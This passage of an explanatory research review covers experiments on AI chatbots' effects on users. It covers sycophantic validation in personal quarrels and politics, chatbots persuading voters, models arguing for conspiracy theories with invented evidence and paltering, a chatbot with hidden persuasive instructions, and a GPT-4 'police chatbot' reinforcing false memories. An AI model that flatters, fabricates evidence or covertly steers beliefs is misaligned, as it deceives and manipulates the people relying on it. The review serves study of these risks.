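| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 1.04 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

The percentages depend on where the scale starts. If it had run from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same answers in the live chat would have given a rise of about 33% instead of 25%. The differences in points are easier to interpret. Together with the percentages, they imply that people in the live chat rated themselves at about 4.2 after the non-sycophantic chatbot, close to the midpoint of 4, and at about 5.2 after the sycophantic one. Their willingness to make repairs was about 4.9 after the non-sycophantic chatbot and 4.4 after the sycophantic one, so even the sycophantic chatbot's users leaned slightly towards making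 amends.

By the same arithmetic, the groups that got sycophantic replies rated themselves between 5.1 and 5.3 in all three experiments. The effect was smaller in the live chat because the comparison group there rated itself higher than the comparison groups in the imagined disputes. Perhaps people resist criticism of their own conduct more than criticism of a character they are playing. Or perhaps the live-chat participants were in the wrong less often, since their disputes, unlike the imagined ones, had not been chosen because they were in the wrong.

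The live chat is still the most important of the three. Someone reading a written dilemma knows only what the paragraph says and loses nothing by admitting they behaved badly in an imagined situation. People in the live chat knew the other person, had already formed a view of the quarrel, and could argue back. Cheng and colleagues also checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial ones do. However, they steered people towards ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly so that beliefs could change. Someone who has brooded over a quarrel for years might change their mind less.

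Nobody knows who was in the right in those 800 conflicts, so the answers can't be marked true or false. But random assignment makes the two groups about equally blameworthy on average, so differences in what they had done cannot explain the full-point gap between their ratings. At least one group was misjudging itself, though the experiment doesn't show which.

Willingness to apologise is also only a stated intention. The closest measure of behaviour was the letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of the participants who received non-sycophantic replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones. The difference is large, but the analysis was exploratory and participants did not have to send the letters. Another exploratory analysis suggests that the effect arose partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned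 the other person's point of view less often.

### Tone and labels

In the first written experiment, a warm tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt and no significant effect on their willingness to repair the relationship.

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply they read and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply. People trusted the supposed human more and thought its advice was better. But the label did not significantly change how they judged the quarrel, or how much a sycophantic reply affected that judgment.

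Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar in live chats. They showed some users of a sycophantic chatbot a permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others no banner. The confidence intervals are consistent with at most a small benefit, about 0.15 standard deviations, on either outcome. The test was weak, since most people who use a chatbot presumably know that it is one. It also adds no evidence about the size of sycophancy's effect, because every participant talked to the sycophantic version.

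In the second written experiment, sycophantic replies had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser more objective. But people may not be good at judging objectivity, since participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective (Stanford University, 2026). The main effects remained after Cheng and colleagues accounted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, so they do not seem to be confined to a few unusually gullible people.

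### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked for similar effects on political views in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short chat with GPT-4o, then gave both ratings again. The chatbot validated the views of one group and questioned those of another. A third group used the chatbot without special instructions, and a fourth talked to it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

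Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty. Disagreeable chatbots reduced both, so the effect depended on whether the chatbot agreed with them. After sycophantic chats, people were also more inclined to consider themselves better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. They saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In this respect they resembled the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

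A more extreme attitude to gun control isn't necessarily a false belief, because the question is partly about values. The added certainty is easier to count as a harm because, as in Dana's case, the chatbot would have agreed whatever the user said.

These effects came from chatbots instructed to take a side. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the same experiments as finding that standard models had no effect and that explicitly sycophantic and anti-sycophantic versions only sometimes shifted attitudes. On that reading, the experiments show how a chatbot more sycophantic than the ones people had at the time could affect political opinions.

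In the third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts were the main reason that attitudes became more extreme and more certain, and validation was the main reason that people enjoyed the chat. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of a chatbot's arguments supporting the user's leaning predicted its effect on decisions better than its agreement did, and that flattery was the weakest predictor. In Batista and Griffiths's number-rule puzzle, slanted examples also misled people even without praise.

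### Novices with a faulty program

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked participants to repair faulty machine-learning programs, a task that, unlike most political questions, has correct answers. The participants were 24 undergraduates at one university who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student worked on two programs, each with four planted faults, for 10 to 15 minutes per program. They used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other.

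For both chatbots, a separate language model with access to the solutions looked for misconceptions in what the student wrote and passed any it found to the chatbot. The highly sycophantic chatbot had instructions to validate these misconceptions, while the other had no special instructions and tended to correct them.

Bo and colleagues measured how much each student closed the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one. On average, students closed 49% of the gap with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the highly sycophantic one. The 5% result was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

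The students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after the chat, from −100 for certainly false to 100 for certainly true. Their wrong beliefs moved significantly towards the truth with the less sycophantic chatbot and did not change significantly with the other. This is better evidence that agreement leaves errors uncorrected than that it deepens them, although the researchers describe it as sycophancy reinforcing misconceptions. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots. The less sycophantic one mainly brought the students' confidence closer to the facts.

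Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar degree. But about 47% of the work with the highly sycophantic chatbot consisted of following unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the other. One student asked a misguided question, received irrelevant code based on it, and spent several turns trying to get it to run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

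Seventeen of the 24 students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and they rated the two as similarly helpful and reliable. Some noticed a difference but put it down to how they had asked their questions. One of them blamed a poor result with the sycophantic chatbot on having asked it uninformed questions.

The gap between 49% and 5% is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use. The less sycophantic chatbot received hints drawn indirectly from the solutions, which an assistant wouldn't normally have. The highly sycophantic one was less accurate when students had misconceptions, and the experiment can't separate the effect of its agreement from the effect of its bad advice. The experiment also had no group working without a chatbot.

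Bo and colleagues had the students write down their hypotheses before they began, and encouraged them to start the chat with these. In pilot sessions, people who just asked what was wrong with the code revealed little about their own beliefs, and the two chatbots behaved much alike. Sycophancy of this kind may therefore do less damage when people ask open questions, though the experiment did not test that.

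### Compared with what?

The comparison chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live chat experiment disapproved of what the user had done, so the one-point difference in feeling "in the right" combines the effects of approval and disapproval. If people would have rated themselves at 5.0 without any chat, approval raised the rating by about 0.2 and disapproval lowered it by 0.8. If they would have said 4.4, approval raised it by 0.8 and disapproval lowered it by about 0.2. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and report that people often took supposedly neutral replies as implicit approval.

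Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the project, told Stanford University that sycophancy is making users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". A comparison with a disapproving chatbot is not enough to support that claim.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports experiments that do include a neutral chatbot. The researchers had a language model answer without taking a position, then used a second pass to remove any remaining validating language. In one experiment, 1,099 people each had one conversation with a chatbot about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

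This is the closest thing so far to a null result for quarrels, but it is not a direct replication. It measured blame and perspective-taking, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they thought they were and whether they would make amends. If people do hear approval in neutral replies, the comparison will also understate the effect of sycophancy. In another of the experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation, and there was a difference even against a neutral baseline. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt that it gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do next, by 0.39 standard deviations.

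Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made with a chatbot to decisions made without one. An ordinary chatbot drew people with opposite leanings closer together, which most experts did not expect. Before learning the result, 82% of 249 researchers predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push such people further apart. Most of the decisions were real choices with money attached, so the experiment also avoids the weakness of stated intentions. The result was about the same for tasks that raised moral questions as for those that did not.

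However, the chats also made people more confident that they had decided well, including in tasks with no correct answer. Accuracy improved too in the tasks that had a correct answer, so at least some of the confidence there may have been justified, but there is no way to tell whether it was in the other tasks.

This reassurance does not automatically extend to quarrels, because a row with a brother puts a person's self-image at stake in a way that deciding how much money to give a stranger does not. None of these experiments measured how right people feel about a quarrel when they have not talked to anyone. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a chatbot that takes people's side leaves them surer of themselves than one that criticises them, but it does not yet show that they would have been better off without a chatbot.

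### Whether the effects last

All the results above come from questions people answered in the same sitting as the chat. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also reports the longest experiment, a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. The researchers assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations, each at least seven turns long, about personal matters where approval could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

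The trial showed little sign of lasting damage to judgment. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on people's intellectual humility (their readiness to accept that they may be wrong) or on how they rated themselves against the average person. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, found inflated self-ratings. The boost may fade between a flattering chat and a later survey, or depend on the topic or comparison group. With about 340 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a small effect.

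People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one. Their certainty stayed level or declined slightly over the three weeks.

This result is weak evidence against delusional spirals because the trial was poorly suited to producing one. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, and people chose from 16 topics, so no single belief was likely to receive the dozens of rounds of validation assumed in the simulations.

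The clearest changes were in participants' relationships with other people. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also came 0.37 points closer, on a similar scale, to treating the chatbot as the equal of friends and family when they wanted advice. That shift appeared early and lasted through all three weeks, but they did not spend less time with others.

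A shorter experiment with 592 people suggests how this could begin. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their situation, and were more likely to feel they had already talked it through enough. The differences were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations. Both could weaken a person's ability to correct a false belief, though neither is a false belief itself. If Dana feels she has finished discussing the lunch, she is less likely to ask her mother, who was there, what happened.

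None of these experiments followed up with participants weeks after their last conversation with the chatbot, so they don't show whether the effect lasts. A participant who felt a point more "in the right" after eight turns may have returned to their earlier view by the evening. Or they may have decided not to call the other person, which gave them a reason to keep believing they owed no apology.

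## How far can a chatbot that argues its own position move people's beliefs?

Whoever writes a chatbot's standing instructions can tell it to push a view that the user does not hold. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). That was probably too clumsy to persuade many people, but researchers have measured how persuasive a chatbot can be when it argues well. Most of their experiments concern political opinions, which often have no right answer, so the experiments are better at measuring influence than harm.

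### Political opinions after a short conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, those who talked to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to the position it argued for. The figures for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were 10.5 and 9.1 points. Conversations with two of OpenAI's models moved people 41% and 52% further than a 200-word message by the same model did.

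Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments before national elections, as Waldron (2026) describes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard so much about both candidates. Lisa Argyle, a social scientist who did not take part, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that such a chat changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not how they feel about their own.

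These numbers are hard to judge without a human comparison. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that ordinary online workers moved the other person by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite competitive debaters, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, moved them by 8.3. The AI models averaged about 14. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. All the conversations were in writing between strangers, a format that suits language models better than canvassers.

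Most of the change fades. In the British experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about a third remained in the United States. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people again after a median of ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level.

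A chatbot can also change what people do without changing much of what they believe. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that a persuasive chat made people more likely to sign a real petition, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so a rise in signing is poor evidence that beliefs have changed.

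### Persuading by the number of claims

The models persuaded people without relying on psychological tricks or knowing much about them. In the British experiments, giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Making a model larger helped, but less than changing how its developer trained it after the initial stage. Of eight sets of instructions, the most effective was simply to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values did worse than either.

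Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting a model's messages to about the length and speed of the debaters' messages, which cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The model then did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The restricted model also wrote less and replied more slowly, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the claims, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

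Chatbots can become less accurate when they pack in more claims. Across the British experiments, the fact-checking model rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive settings would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, with 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained about six, with 16% inaccurate. A user would therefore see six or seven inaccurate claims instead of roughly one.

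When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so the trade-off does not mean that falsehoods persuade better. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election experiments, told Science News that a chatbot that needs very many facts will "eventually … run out of good ones". The trade-off also does not always hold, since among models that had received the same later training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

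Inaccurate claims, though, seem to work about as well on listeners as accurate ones. In the contest with human persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the other party had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Someone who leaves such a conversation feeling well informed may therefore be more confident than the evidence warrants, whichever side they end up on.

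### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Conspiracy theories are a better test of harm because most of them are false. In the best-known study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that a short conversation in which a model answered a believer with relevant evidence substantially reduced belief in the theory. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine such trials that found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations.

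A model has much less evidence to draw on about an event from last week than about the moon landing. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could still reduce belief in a conspiracy soon after an event. The experiments began within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants), and all participants suspected a conspiracy. A conversation with the model lowered belief by about seven points out of 100 compared with a chat about something else. Compared with a list of the known facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 points more in the Trump experiment and 6.5 points more in the Kirk one.

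In the conversations about the Trump shooting, the model relied less on facts than it had with older theories, and more on urging caution while so little was known. That is a reasonable way to improve someone's calibration, since missing evidence is a reason to be less sure of any explanation. Compared with a chat about something else, discussing Kirk's death increased trust in the official account, but discussing the Trump shooting did not. The later effects are uncertain. Two months afterwards, people who had discussed the Trump shooting were less likely to believe that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. Discussing Kirk's death had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church several weeks later, although belief in conspiracies in general was slightly lower.

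The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. A separate fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale and how many of the claims in favour of the theory were false.

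| Chatbot | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
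| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference because the standard version promoted a conspiracy theory just as readily. In one conversation it invented evidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and the participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99%. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

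The truth had some advantage, though not a consistent one on average. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Telling the chatbot to be accurate weakened only its arguments for the theories, partly because it refused to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations and often argued against it instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as the standard version's, presumably because accurate evidence for most of these theories is scarcer than accurate evidence against them.

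GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly didn't follow the researchers' instructions. It promoted the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in it fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this use, though the other three companies had not done so with the models tested.

People who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the chatbot had misled them, and had a second conversation that corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to well below its level before the first conversation. This shows that the new beliefs were easy to reverse when the correction was immediate and came from the same kind of source. In ordinary life, the correction might come weeks later, from someone the person trusts less, or not at all.

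### A writing assistant with opinions

A model can influence someone who never asked for its opinion and isn't arguing with it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text slanted for or against social media as they wrote. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with the assistant were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

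*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and published in March 2026, confirmed in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people that biased autocomplete suggestions can shift users' views. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text.

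Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Participants were also unaware that their opinions had changed. A general warning is little help to a writer if each suggestion looks reasonable and the writer feels free to reject it.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. They then rewrote the suggestions in their own tone and added their own experiences, which could make the assistant's argument feel like their own. The study can't establish that this caused their opinions to change. The process resembles the case of the simulated chatbot that misled its user with a selection of true facts, except that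 here the participants helped make the selection convincing.

AI-assisted writing can also mislead readers about the writer. In Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues' *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI help, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which were assisted. With AI help, the writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more socially privileged. Many writers objected when they learned of these distortions, but still preferred the assisted version. If many people write this way, readers could come to think that the public holds stronger opinions than it does.

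### When persuasion becomes distortion

People persuade one another all the time, and democracy depends on it. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle describes an ideal in which people change their opinions after considering the evidence for a range of views, which they can do only if they have reliable information about many positions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven leading models changed political attitudes more than campaign advertisements did. It still treats persuasion as legitimate in itself, and says the danger lies in particular uses, such as foreign interference, the manipulation of vulnerable people and large-scale misinformation.

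GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories when it was instructed to be accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the overall averages. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A fact-checker who looks at one sentence at a time will miss it, because the chatbot misleads by leaving things out.

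A chatbot can also bring people closer to the truth with false claims. When the version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued against conspiracy theories, 11.8% of its claims were false. People it talked out of a false theory gave it up partly for bad reasons, and they may be too confident about some of the details.

Another requirement is that people should know that someone is trying to persuade them. Knowing this matters for consent and lets people look up the other side, but it seems to be weak protection. According to Nature Asia, participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and their views still shifted. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time when a chatbot promoted those products, even with a "Sponsored" label and a briefing beforehand. They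 chose one 26.8% of the time when the chatbot only placed sponsored products first in its list.

Knowing about a specific bias may reduce a chatbot's influence more than knowing that it is trying to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT became less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. But in that experiment ChatGPT was correcting economic misconceptions by arguing for the consensus among economists, so suspicion made people less receptive to information that would probably have improved their beliefs. Any warning about chatbots could have the same effect.

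The best way to tell whether a chatbot has distorted someone's belief may be to check whether the new belief survives once the person learns how the chatbot produced it and hears what it left out. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came close to testing this. Corrections undid the effect of arguments for conspiracy theories, but in their last experiment the effect of arguments against the theories survived a correction of the chatbot's errors. By this standard, the arguments for the theories mostly distorted people's beliefs, while the arguments against them mostly did not.

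How long a change in belief lasts doesn't show whether it would survive reflection, or whether people would endorse it if they knew its source. People forget good arguments too, so the drop from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months doesn't show that they reconsidered and changed their minds. A belief can also last because nobody challenges it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was still detectable after two weeks, though the study had only about 50 participants and the later result was barely significant (p = 0.043).

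### Smaller effects outside the laboratory

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a set topic with a chatbot that argued its case throughout. In ordinary life, a chatbot can persuade someone only if the subject comes up. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) therefore treats exposure to a persuasive message and acceptance of it as separate steps. It estimates that persuading one voter costs $48–74 by chatbot and about $100 by traditional campaigning, and concludes that the threat is limited for now because it is difficult to get people to take part.

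Velez and colleagues tested this with 3,160 registered voters, who used a specially built chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of this second group had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

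Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the question, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by one, which they could not distinguish from zero.

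Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that comes up easily and added features to encourage talk about the economy. But among people who did hear the chatbot's side, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert conversation included 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. That fits the finding that chatbots are more persuasive when they make more claims.

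Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that the laboratory figures are probably too low, because real exposure is continuous and cumulative. The field experiment gives some evidence against this, since weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up, and people who had more of the persuasive conversations did not change their beliefs more than people who had fewer.

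Exposure to opposing views may also limit the damage, and people's reluctance to repeat doubtful claims could help keep those views in the majority. In their last experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to draft a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the chat. When the chatbot argued against the theory, participants became much less willing to share posts supporting it and much more willing to share posts opposing it. When the chatbot argued for the theory, it had little effect on what they would share, even where it had changed what they privately believed.

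A company could try harder than Velez and colleagues did, for instance by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, but it would risk its customers noticing. Even with the study's more restrained chatbot, users were slightly more likely to say it seemed biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The field experiment is less reassuring about people who raise a subject themselves. Such conversations are a small share of the total. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of conversations with Claude in the United States. But someone who asks a chatbot about a conspiracy theory every evening gets the exposure that the covert campaign lacked, and may hear few opposing views.

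## Can a chatbot change what people remember?

Most people accept that some of their opinions came from others, but they treat their memories as first-hand evidence. If Dana comes to remember her brother shouting first, she will probably not think to check that memory, and she may rely on it the next time they argue about who should apologise.

### How a question can become part of a memory

People recall an event by rebuilding it from partial traces and filling the gaps with what they expect or have learned since. In 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car crash and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher estimates when asked about cars that "smashed" into each other than about cars that "hit" each other. A week later, those who had been asked the "smashed" question were also more likely to remember broken glass, although the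 film showed none. Psychologists call it the misinformation effect when misleading information that people receive after an event changes what they report about it.

Someone who reports a false detail may still remember the true one but defer to a witness who claims otherwise. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, tested how much this deference matters. Their participants watched a car accident made in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*, later read statements from other supposed witnesses, and then said which traffic sign they had seen. Those who had read a misleading statement chose the correct sign less often. The researchers then repeated the experiment with four possible answers instead of two, and had participants bet points on their answers to encourage them to report what they remembered. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so it seems to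 be partly deference and partly a real change in memory.

### A robbery and a police chatbot

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test of the misinformation effect with a language model. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a store. After a few minutes of Pac-Man, three groups of 50 answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot.

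One group answered the questions in an online survey. A second answered them in a chat with a scripted chatbot that only asked the questions, and a third talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that also commented on the answers. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. A control group of 50 skipped the questions. Everyone then took a memory test that covered the five false details, and nearly all took it again a week later. The table shows how often people reported the false details as true.

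| Group | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

In the first test, people who had used the generative chatbot accepted more than three times as many false details as the control group. A week later, they accepted less than twice as many as the control group, because the control group's errors had nearly doubled. The control group never saw the misleading questions, so they may have picked up the false details from the memory test itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that chatbots produce more stable false memories, since the figures for both chatbot groups hardly changed. But on the first day, those groups may already have accepted most of the suggestions they ever would.

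The chat format alone may add little, since the scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ significantly. The generative chatbot's comments added about ten percentage points (p = 0.04). When one participant agreed that there had been a camera where the robbers left the car, GPT-4 called the answer correct and repeated the false detail, so the participant encountered it a second time. GPT-4 also invented a reason to think the camera was important, saying it had probably filmed the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

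Another participant doubted a question that mentioned a robber's tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen one. Chan and colleagues attribute the effect partly to sycophancy, but here the chatbot contradicted the user, which can also damage self-trust.

The paper also reports that people who used the generative chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, but this difference partly reflects how many people had a false memory at all. Confidence in any false memory scored at least 1 on the researchers' scale, so the control group could average 0.48 only if people with no false memories counted as zero. In the first test, the generative chatbot group was not significantly more or less confident than the survey or scripted groups, although after a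 week it was more confident than the scripted group.

### False details in an article and in photographs

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read a summary of the article, others discussed it with GPT-4o, and a control group did neither. Some summaries and chatbots were honest, while others were misleading and mixed false details with true ones. Participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article, including five about the false details.

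Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false details and the fewest true ones. According to the original paper's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that this increase was too small to rule out chance. Conversation therefore seems to have misled people more than reading did. But with 36 people in each of the five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the summary.

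The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in their accurate memories than the honest conditions did. In the robbery experiment, confidence in accurate memories was about the same in every group. Losing confidence in accurate memories would harm self-trust, but it could also be a reasonable reaction from people who noticed that the chatbot contradicted the article.

Images can have a similar effect. For *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man, and then saw a second set. Depending on the group, the second set contained the same photographs, versions in which the researchers had used AI to edit half of them, or five-second AI videos made from either set. One edit changed a woman's expression, and another added a military vehicle. The researchers then asked what the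 original photographs had shown. These are the results for the 12 photographs that had edited versions:

| Second set | False recall | Correct recall | Confidence in false recall (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 19% | 66% | 4.5 |
| Videos of original photographs | 24% | 58% | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 31% | 54% | 5.0 |
| Videos of edited photographs | 39% | 44% | 5.4 |

In the remaining cases, people said they were unsure. The groups did equally well on the 12 unedited photographs, which is good evidence that the edits caused the errors. The researchers report significantly higher confidence than in the control group only for videos of edited photographs.

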